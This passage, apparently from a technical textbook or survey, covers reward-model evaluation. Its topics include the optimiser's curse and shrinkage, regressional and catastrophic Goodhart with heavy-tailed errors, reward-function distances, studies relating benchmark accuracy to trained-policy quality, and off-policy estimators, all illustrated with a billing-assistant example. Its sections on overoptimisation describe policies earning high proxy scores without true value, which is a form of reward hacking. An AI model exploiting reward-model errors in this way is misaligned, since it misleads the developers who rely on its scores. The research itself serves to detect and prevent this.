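In the login example, the recommendation depends on the prior. The calculation here uses the overall success rate of 0.645 as the prior mean and derives each error's variance from that rate and the number of calls. If the company thinks that true success rates vary between kinds of reply with a standard deviation of 0.10, the reassuring message shrinks from 0.80 to 0.692 and still beats the list of steps, which shrinks from 0.70 to 0.686. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the list of steps wins by 0.669 to 0.660. The recommendation changes at a standard deviation of about 0.087.

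One way to estimate the spread from the data is to use a *hierarchical* model, which learns the prior's mean and variance from all the options together. A standard calculation from the company's three success rates gives a spread of about 0.05, which would favour the steps, but three rates are too few to rule out either 0 or 0.10. With hundreds of kinds of reply, the estimate would be much more precise.

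A wrong prior also leaves some of the curse in place. Suppose 30 options have true values with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.9, but the true value of that option averages 1.4. An analyst who believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2 multiplies the estimate by 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5 and gets 2.3, which removes only 40% of the overestimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that analysts usually err in this direction, since people who know little tend to choose wide priors.

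Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) presents Smith and Winkler's correction as a straightforward solution. Chris Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness estimates at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He argues that people who understand their uncertainty poorly can seldom defend one prior over another, and that the Bayesian calculation is then no more reliable than careful skepticism and further research. Commenters replied that attacking a particular prior is just as hard, and that every method of picking the most promising option suffers from some form of the curse.

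The replies are right that ranking without a prior doesn't avoid the problem. Ranking by raw estimates gives the same order as using an extremely wide prior, which treats huge differences between options as normal. For the login replies, such a prior is harder to defend than one with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.10. But Smith's objection still matters when reasonable priors lead to different recommendations, as they do here. One commenter proposed favouring options that do well under many reasonable priors. The company could also phone more customers who received the reassuring message, which would settle the matter more convincingly than arguing further about τ.

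Shrinkage is most promising where someone has run many similar comparisons. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a hierarchical method on simulations and on real experiments at Meta. It reports less bias and more reliable margins of error than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated the method's assumptions. These results come from the method's developers, and the experiments measured an outcome for every option. A reward model also scores responses whose outcomes nobody has measured, so the size of its errors on those responses has to be guessed.

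Some corrections need no prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) construct confidence intervals that account for choosing a policy because it looked best in a trial. These intervals correct the claim about the chosen policy's value, but they don't by themselves show whether another policy would have been a better choice.

### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways this happens. They use the name *regressional Goodhart* for the case where the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. The name refers to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

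The optimiser's curse is the same effect, described as an overestimate of the selected option's value. If true values and errors are independent and normal, the shrinkage formula gives the expected true value of a response from its score. When their variances are equal, a response that scores 2 above the mean is worth 1 above it on average, and one that scores 6 above is worth 3 above.

In this simple model, harder optimisation always raises the true value, even as the gap between score and true value widens. Regressional Goodhart with independent normal errors can therefore explain why an optimised policy falls short of its score, but not overoptimisation, where further optimisation lowers the true value. Overoptimisation requires errors that either have a different distribution or depend on the response's true value.

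### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. An example of a heavy tail is a quantity that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The average excess of the largest of K independent errors, in standard deviations, is then very different:

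| Number of options | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors (1/t³) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

With three options, the heavy-tailed errors do less harm than normal ones. An analyst who examined only small searches would have no warning of what happens in a large one.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

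The construction adds a small probability of extremely high scores. Suppose scores under the reference policy exceed t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives responses scoring above 1,000 with probability 0.01 instead of one in a billion. These responses score 1,500 on average, so the expected score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is about 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) − 0.01 = 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million and a new probability of 0.00001, the expected score still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

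The divergence falls because the new probability shrinks a thousandfold while the logarithm less than doubles. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which offsets the smaller probability, so the divergence doesn't vanish. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the heavy-tailed one, raising the mean by 15 would take a divergence of at least 150 nats.

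If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost none of it. A divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise the mean of a normally distributed true value by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when a policy gets an enormous score but no more true value than the reference policy.

The theorem doesn't assume that error and true value are independent. It applies to language models because a response grows one token at a time, the only randomness comes from the model's choices, and the score depends only on the finished text. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. The model learns from responses it writes during training, and the model in the example would almost never write one that has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both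 grow during training, in which case the true value might grow too. Limiting scores rules out the catastrophe, but it can distort the objective where extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a stock-trading program.

They also studied a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept responses eventually falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because responses that pass a very high threshold usually do so through an enormous error, and such responses are no better on average than any others. Independent noise alone can therefore cause overoptimisation, although it can't push the average below the reference policy's.

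Kwa and colleagues show that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

Independence between the error and the true value matters a great deal here. In one of their counterexamples, the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average and zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails. Yet a high threshold selects almost entirely middling responses rather than exceptional ones, because only middling responses can have large errors. This is the problem of unequal noise again, and shrinkage would correct it only if the analyst knew which responses had noisy scores.

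Kwa and colleagues checked which case applies in practice using two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary responses, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search did not find the kind of gains at little KL divergence that the theorem describes.

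This is reasonable evidence that those two models were light-tailed where the researchers looked, but the researchers could search only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also measured the scores rather than the errors, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The result may not carry over to other reward models.

If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed with their gold reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true values are not independent. The features that earn a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. The reassuring message would be an example if raters liked its apologies, since each apology takes the place of a step that might have helped the customer log in.

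## Choosing one estimator by how well it predicts the resulting policy

Shrinkage gives a developer a more realistic estimate of a policy's value, but estimators may still recommend different policies. The most direct test is to optimise a policy against each estimator, measure each policy's actual value, and keep the estimator that produced the best policy. For a language model, that can require a training run and thousands of human judgements per estimator, so developers look for measures that predict the result with less work.

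### Scoring every policy with every estimator

One inexpensive method needs no new outcome data:

1. Put the estimators' scores on a common scale. For each estimator, subtract the average score that the reference policy's responses get on each prompt, then divide by the standard deviation of what remains.
2. Optimise lightly against each estimator, for example by best-of-n with n = 16.
3. Score every resulting policy with every estimator.

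Estimators A and B from the billing example, which tied on mean squared error, both predict the share of problems solved, so they need no rescaling. The table shows their scores when the company always sends the reply that an estimator ranks highest:

| Policy | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing mix of replies | 0.557 | 0.630 |
| Always e (recommended by A) | 0.800 | 0.285 |
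| Always d (recommended by B) | 0.700 | 0.785 |

Always sending e loses 0.785 − 0.285 = 0.50 if B is right, while always sending d loses only 0.10 if A is right. The company should therefore send e only if it thinks A is more than five times as likely as B to be right, a probability above 83%. Reply d also beats the existing mix under both estimators, while e does far worse than the mix under B.

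Optimising too lightly can hide this difference. With best-of-n, the losses are:

| Strength of optimisation | Loss of A's policy under B | Loss of B's policy under A |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| n = 16 | 0.130 | 0.036 |
| Always the top reply | 0.500 | 0.100 |

At n = 2 the two policies look about equally risky, because reply e rarely appears among two drafts. The table is worth making for several values of n, including one close to the strength planned for deployment.

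The table can't show an error that all the estimators share. If B had also valued e at 0.80, both estimators would have recommended e and the table would have shown no loss, although e solves only 20% of problems. The losses also depend on which estimators the analyst includes. One estimator with absurd scores can make a good policy look dangerous, and five near-copies of A would make e look widely supported. Rescaling can also distort the table. If an estimator gives almost the same score to every common reply, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a modest difference on a rare reply into a very large one.

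Because of the optimiser's curse, an estimator's score for its own policy is no evidence that the policy is good. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reward models to guide a language model's writing, then used each reward model to score its guided text against unguided text. One reward model scored its own guided text higher at least 99.8% of the time at every model size, but that text matched what users had actually written slightly less closely than the unguided text did.

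### Distances between reward functions

One can also measure how far apart two reward functions are without finding a policy for either. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed the best-known such measure in 2021, under the name EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores two kinds of difference that never change the best policy, potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number. The calculation has four steps:

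1. Choose a *coverage distribution* D, which sets how much weight each transition from state s through action a to state s′ gets.
2. Remove any shaping from each reward function R by computing

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from fixed distributions.

3. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two results, with transitions drawn from D.
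4. Report the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

Step 2 works because adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to R adds every Φ term to the formula twice, with opposite signs. If each conversation consists of a single reply, this step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. The distances between the three billing estimators and the true values are then easy to compute:

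| | D follows the data | All five reply types equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Estimator B | 0 | 0 |
| Estimator C | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Mean squared error didn't distinguish A from B, and ranking accuracy put A ahead of C. The distance puts A last under both choices of D. The choice of D still matters a lot, because C's error is on two common replies and A's is on a rare one.

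A small distance limits regret. In the single-reply case, let d be the distance, σ the standard deviation of the true values under D, and p(a) the share of reply a in D. The inequality that bounded regret in the billing example then gives

$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;2\sigma d\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{p(a^*)}+\frac{1}{p(\hat a)}}$$

When D follows the data, the limit for A is 0.70 and the actual regret is 0.50. As with mean squared error, the limit is loose for rare replies. Gleave and colleagues proved a similar bound for tasks with many steps. Their bound is larger when the two optimal policies make a transition much more often than it occurs in D, so even a small distance allows high regret if optimisation takes the policy far outside D.

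In 2024, Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that remove shaping using the environment's actual behaviour, rescale the rewards to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. They proved that these distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a large distance means that optimising one reward function could do serious harm under the other, and a small distance rules this out.

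As Wen and colleagues point out, this theory assumes access to the true reward function, which developers of language models don't have. They can compute only the distance between two candidates. For A and B it is 0.59, so at least one of them is badly wrong. To find out which, someone has to judge actual responses, and these judgements are usually used to compute ranking accuracy.

### Ten reward models, each taking a turn as gold

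Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the candidate's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement in gold score its policy achieved. They defined the possible improvement as the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

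They measured the relationship mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that they ran without a KL penalty.

A developer will use only one reward model, so identifying the best candidate by accuracy matters more than ranking all of them well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models tailored to individual users, therefore includes measures that give extra weight to the top of the ranking. Wen and colleagues recorded where the most accurate candidate's policy ranked and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Picking the second-best policy every time would give 0.50.

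In one idealised case, accuracy says everything about a reward model. Suppose its score is the true value plus independent normal noise, as in regressional Goodhart, and let s be the share of the scores' variance that comes from true values. By a standard result for normal variables,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

This s is also the shrinkage factor, so it gives the share of any gain in score that is real. That share is 35% at an accuracy of 70%, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. In this case, a developer could simply choose the most accurate reward model.

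Wen and colleagues calculated the same relationship numerically and found reward models that departed from it. With one gold model, the gold score barely fell as n grew, while with another it fell noticeably for almost every candidate, including candidates of similar accuracy. Randomly flipping labels is also a fairly mild way to degrade a reward model. The candidates a developer would compare in practice also differ in their training data and starting models, so accuracy may predict their policies less well than it did here.

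### What to put in the accuracy test

For the same ten reward models, how well accuracy predicted results depended on the test data. With best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with results on coding prompts but only 0.24 with results on maths prompts. With PPO, measuring accuracy and results on the same category of prompt didn't reliably improve the prediction, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects responses to others.

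Using responses written by the model that the developer plans to optimise did not consistently improve the test. Compared with RewardBench's original mixture of responses, it lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. The quality of the responses had a larger effect. The most informative comparisons paired a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which leads to responses near the top of the gold model's ranking.

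Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Those gains are small compared with the variation between repeated samples. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt helped best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not significantly help PPO.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found much larger differences between test designs. They studied 14 public reward models on maths problems, where anyone can check whether an answer is correct. For each one they plotted two curves as best-of-n grew stronger, the reward predicted by the reward model, g, and the reward actually achieved, f. Their *degree of overoptimisation* is the area between the curves relative to the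 area under the second:

$$\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and k marks the strongest optimisation tested. The measure tracked results well for both best-of-n and PPO, but it required more than 500,000 evaluations per reward model. They therefore looked for a cheaper test that would predict it.

The original RewardBench maths test pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Accuracy on this test explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimisation. Solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens, while step-by-step solutions written by a model averaged 407, so length alone could often identify the correct solution. The researchers then compared one machine-written correct solution with nine incorrect ones from various models, and counted a success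 only if the correct solution scored higher than all nine. Accuracy on this version explained 94% of the variation. Average accuracy across the nine separate comparisons explained 85%.

It makes sense that the stricter test did better, because a single overrated response is enough to make best-of-n go wrong, and an average can hide that response among eight that the reward model scored properly. Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against choosing a test purely because it predicts overoptimisation. One design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results.

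### Accuracy across many public reward models

*RewardBench 2* has the largest comparison of benchmark scores with best-of-n results. In most of its categories, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from a single language model on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the test scores of the responses they chose.

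That figure depends partly on how much the 113 reward models vary in quality. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, a group whose scores varied only a quarter as much would show a correlation of about 0.40. A developer choosing among five strong candidates is closer to this narrower case. The benchmark is good at ruling out weak reward models, but small differences in score near the top are much less reliable.

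Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparison model trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged about the same as the comparison model. Higher benchmark scores brought no clear further gain.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO. Performance fell when the reward model and policy started from different language models, as already mentioned, and also when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the top model.

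The level results for PPO may be somewhat too favourable, because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy across a range of settings. A reward model could still get a good result if the policy overoptimised it late in training, as long as an earlier version of the policy was good. But a developer without a reliable test wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Reward models judged by real users

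All of these studies measured results with a gold model or with test questions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments instead. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the approach of training a language model with a reward model.) Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human comparisons. It also contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and an automatic check marked each response correct or incorrect.

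The researchers used nine popular reward models to test which of the benchmark's measures mattered. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring response to each prompt with another drawn from the rest. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen response in each pair. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes over six days.

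Five of the reward models raised the language model's rating, by 11 to 38 points. The other four lowered it by a few points, which is within the margin of error. The size of the reward model did not predict the rating. One with 7 billion parameters led to a rating of 1204, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family led to 1173. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings. But the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and selecting candidates by a measure makes it less useful for distinguishing between them.

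Among the measures Frick and colleagues tested, plain accuracy on human comparisons best predicted how well the resulting policy performed. They also had each reward model rank 20 language models overall and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the policy's performance, probably because averaging over thousands of responses hides errors on individual ones. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted performance better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit weakness in any one area during training.

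Their headline correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures and categories, so the optimiser's curse applies to the winning measure. Among fifty unrelated measures with no predictive value, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.7 with nine results. Their measures overlap a good deal, which makes chance a weaker explanation, but the winning measure will probably do worse on another set of reward models. Their results are for DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, and may not carry over to PPO.

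### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Policy-gradient training can fail to make progress even with a perfectly accurate reward model. The reason lies in *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the current policy is likely to write. For one prompt it is

$$V=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often. Scores of 1 and 0 give a variance of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.0001. Both sets of scores have perfect accuracy.

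Training moves each parameter in proportion to the derivative of the average score. If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, that derivative is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

The sum of its squares over all responses can't exceed V, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). When V is small, the first steps of training are also small. The KL penalty has no effect at the start, because its derivative is zero at the reference policy.

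Razin and colleagues showed that the derivatives don't grow quickly after a few steps, so training stays slow. Policy-gradient training needs time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the average true reward by a given amount, where V is averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact derivatives and very small steps.

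They also proved that, for the simpler policies with a separate parameter for each response, an almost completely inaccurate reward model can work quickly. If it scores one very good response much higher than any other, the policy learns to write that response even if the reward model misranks all the rest. Variance also helps explain why the best reward model in their experiments depended on the starting policy, since a reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly identical scores to another's. For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

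Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, so reward models need a common scale before comparing their variances is meaningful. Rescaling fixes scores that are close together everywhere, but it doesn't help if the reward model separates other models' responses well and gives nearly equal scores to the current policy's.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models and tracked its gold score. They made one reward model from the gold model by shrinking the differences in reward between responses while preserving their ranking. It had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. The others had accuracies between 59% and 66% on the policy's own responses, and variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The gold score rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate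 ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models raised the gold score more than training on the gold score directly.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold score, while accuracy correlated negatively with it. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the experiment used only a few and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

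High variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and this increase didn't help raise the gold score. In longer training with imperfect reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Variance therefore matters most in short training runs, and accuracy matters more as training continues.

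### Personal preferences and written verdicts

Reward model accuracy has predicted policy performance least well in work on individual users' preferences. Rezk and colleagues studied *reward-guided decoding*, in which a reward model helps choose each token as the language model writes. On one dataset, they checked whether a score combining both models ranked preferred responses above rejected ones. The reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted this, with Kendall correlations (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.08 to 0.31.

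They then had language models write titles for scientists' abstracts and compared the results with the scientists' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the best reward-guided methods scored between 45.9 and 46.0 on a measure of word overlap, although the accuracy of their reward models differed by 20 percentage points. The language model scored 48.9 when it was instead shown some of the scientist's earlier abstracts and titles. Word overlap is a crude measure of what someone wants, because a good title may share few words with the original. But guided decoding also requires a reward model to judge unfinished text, which accuracy on complete responses doesn't test.

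Best-of-n can fail in the same area. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four general-purpose reward models to select responses, increasing n from 1 to 64. On three sets of long questions, none of the four did better at 64 than at 1. On a set of scholarly texts, selecting with Skywork-Reward-V2 reduced overlap with the user's own writing by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Malik and colleagues had listed a reward model from the same series first on *RewardBench 2*. A reward model tuned to general quality can steer responses away from a particular person's style, and selecting from more responses makes this worse.

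Specialised benchmarks might help, but the evidence so far is weak. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, reports that its scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results in counselling, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*. The reported p-values correspond to a sample of about nine reward models, which is far too few to establish a difference of that size.

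Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of such models on one dataset correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also checks whether the stated reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.95. The models' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, so accuracy could barely distinguish them. The result still suggests checking the models' reasons when their accuracies are this close.

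### Why the correlations differ so much

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which reward models they compared. Malik and colleagues' 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, and accuracy ranked them well. Frick and colleagues compared nine popular models, and *R-Align* compared models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. A developer who has already discarded the weak candidates should expect accuracy to give only limited help in choosing among the rest.

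The optimiser matters as well. Best-of-n resembles an accuracy test, since the reward model ranks complete responses from a fixed policy. PPO keeps changing the policy, so errors on responses that were once rare become important, and low reward variance can slow learning. A reward model that starts from the same language model as the policy seems to be less affected by these problems. Malik and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence for this pattern than for any explanation of it.

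The test must also measure what the developer wants. General benchmarks predicted results on mathematics, coding and factual questions because they test similar skills, but they did little to predict results on matching an individual's writing style. For the company with the billing assistant, accuracy on public chat data would be a poor predictor of whether customers' problems stay solved.

### A procedure and its costs

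For a developer with five candidate reward models, the evidence supports the following order of work, which spends little until few candidates remain.

1. **Discard clearly weak candidates.** Test accuracy on prompts like those the policy will face, with several plausible wrong responses for each good one, and look at the worst category as well as the average. This takes some labelled data and a single round of scoring. Keep candidates that are within a few points of the best.

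2. **Cross-score best-of-n policies.** Draw 64 responses from the reference policy for each of 500 prompts and have every candidate score all of them. That takes 32,000 responses and 160,000 scores. The same scores give the best-of-n choices for every n up to 64 and fill in the whole cross-scoring table, so this step needs no training and no further responses.

3. **Check the fit with the policy.** This matters only for policy-gradient training. Compute each candidate's reward variance from the scores already collected, and be wary of one that starts from a different language model. If the strongest candidate doesn't match, retrain its recipe on a matching model, which costs one reward-model training run.

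4. **Ask people about the disagreements.** Show raters the responses that the remaining candidates chose on prompts where they chose differently. With two finalists and 250 such prompts, the standard error of the preference share is about 3 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. At two minutes per comparison, this takes about eight hours.

5. **Train short trial policies if the decision is still close.** Give each finalist the same settings and the same amount of training, then have people compare the resulting policies. This is the expensive step, since each finalist needs its own training run and a new set of judgements.

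Raters should judge replies by a standard as close to the real goal as possible. If they only say which reply they like, they may share the reward models' bias toward reassuring messages. Where outcomes can be observed, a few well-chosen ones can be more useful than many preferences.

The company's choice between A and B depends almost entirely on reply e. If the company calls 25 customers who received that reply, A predicts that about 20 will say their problem was solved, and B predicts about 7. If the true rate is 20%, about five should say so, which is enough to reject A.

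## Comparing policies on logged outcomes

Calling more customers takes time, and a company may already have recorded outcomes that could help it choose. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of past decisions to estimate what a different policy would have achieved, without running that policy. But each record shows only the outcome of the reply the assistant sent, not what would have happened if the same customer had received a different one.

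### Three estimates from one log

The *logging policy* $\pi_0$ is the policy that made the recorded decisions. A recorded reply's *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy chose it. Record i holds the customer's situation $x_i$, the reply $a_i$ and the outcome $y_i$. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) compares three ways of estimating the value of a new policy π from n such records.

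The *direct method* (DM) relies entirely on a reward estimator. It averages the predicted rewards of the replies that π would send:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) uses no reward estimator. It reweights the recorded outcomes, so that a reply π would send ten times as often as the logging policy did counts ten times as much:

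$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ of record i is $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$.

The *doubly robust* estimator (DR) starts from the direct method and corrects it with the reward estimator's weighted errors on the log:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

Suppose the billing assistant has been choosing its reply types at random in the usual proportions, and the company has outcomes for 200 customers. The company uses estimator A, fitted to earlier calls, as $\hat r$. Each of the last four columns gives the value of always sending one reply type.

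| Reply type | Propensity | Records | Solved | DM | IPS | DR | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 81 | 41 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.30 | 61 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.20 | 42 | 26 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| d | 0.08 | 12 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| e | 0.02 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For type d, each of the 12 records has a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5. Nine of the 12 customers had their problem solved, so IPS gives 9 × 12.5/200 = 0.56. Estimator A predicted 8.4 successes among them, 0.6 fewer than there were, so DR adds 0.6 × 12.5/200 = 0.04 to A's 0.70.

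The highest-ranked reply is e under the direct method, c under IPS, and d under DR. DR finds the best reply here, but another 200 records could easily give a different result.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The direct method inherits A's errors. A overrates e by 0.60, and a longer log would not remove this bias unless the company refitted A. IPS and DR are unbiased if the propensities are correct and the logging policy has some chance of sending each reply that π would send.

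IPS underrates d here because, by chance, the log contains 12 records of d instead of the expected 16, and IPS in effect counts the four missing records as failures. A common remedy, *self-normalised* IPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This gives 9/12 = 0.75 for d but introduces a small bias.

When π always sends one reply and the customer's situation plays no part, the variance formulas of Dudík and colleagues reduce to

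$$\frac1n\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{p}+\frac{1-p}{p}\,g^2\right]$$

where p is the propensity and r the true success rate. For IPS, g is r itself. For DR, g is the error in the reward estimate. DR is therefore more precise than IPS when the reward estimate is closer to the truth than zero is. That holds for d, where A is exact, and the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.11. For e, A's error of 0.60 is larger than the true value of 0.20, so DR has a standard error of 0.36 against 0.22 for IPS.

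DR is called "doubly robust" because its bias is the error in the reward estimate multiplied by the relative error in the propensity, so the bias is zero if either the estimate or the propensity is correct. Suppose the company believes it sent d twice as often as it did, which halves the weights for d. IPS then averages 0.35 for d, while DR averages the correct 0.70 because A's estimate for d is right. If the company makes the same mistake about e, where A is also wrong, DR averages 0.50, although the true average reward is 0.20.

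Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets. They treated each possible label as an action and hid the result of every action except one chosen at random. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method with a linear model had by far the largest bias, and DR had a smaller overall error than IPS. DR's advantage over IPS grew when they used the estimates to train new classifiers. These conditions suited both weighting methods because every action was equally likely and the researchers knew the propensities exactly.

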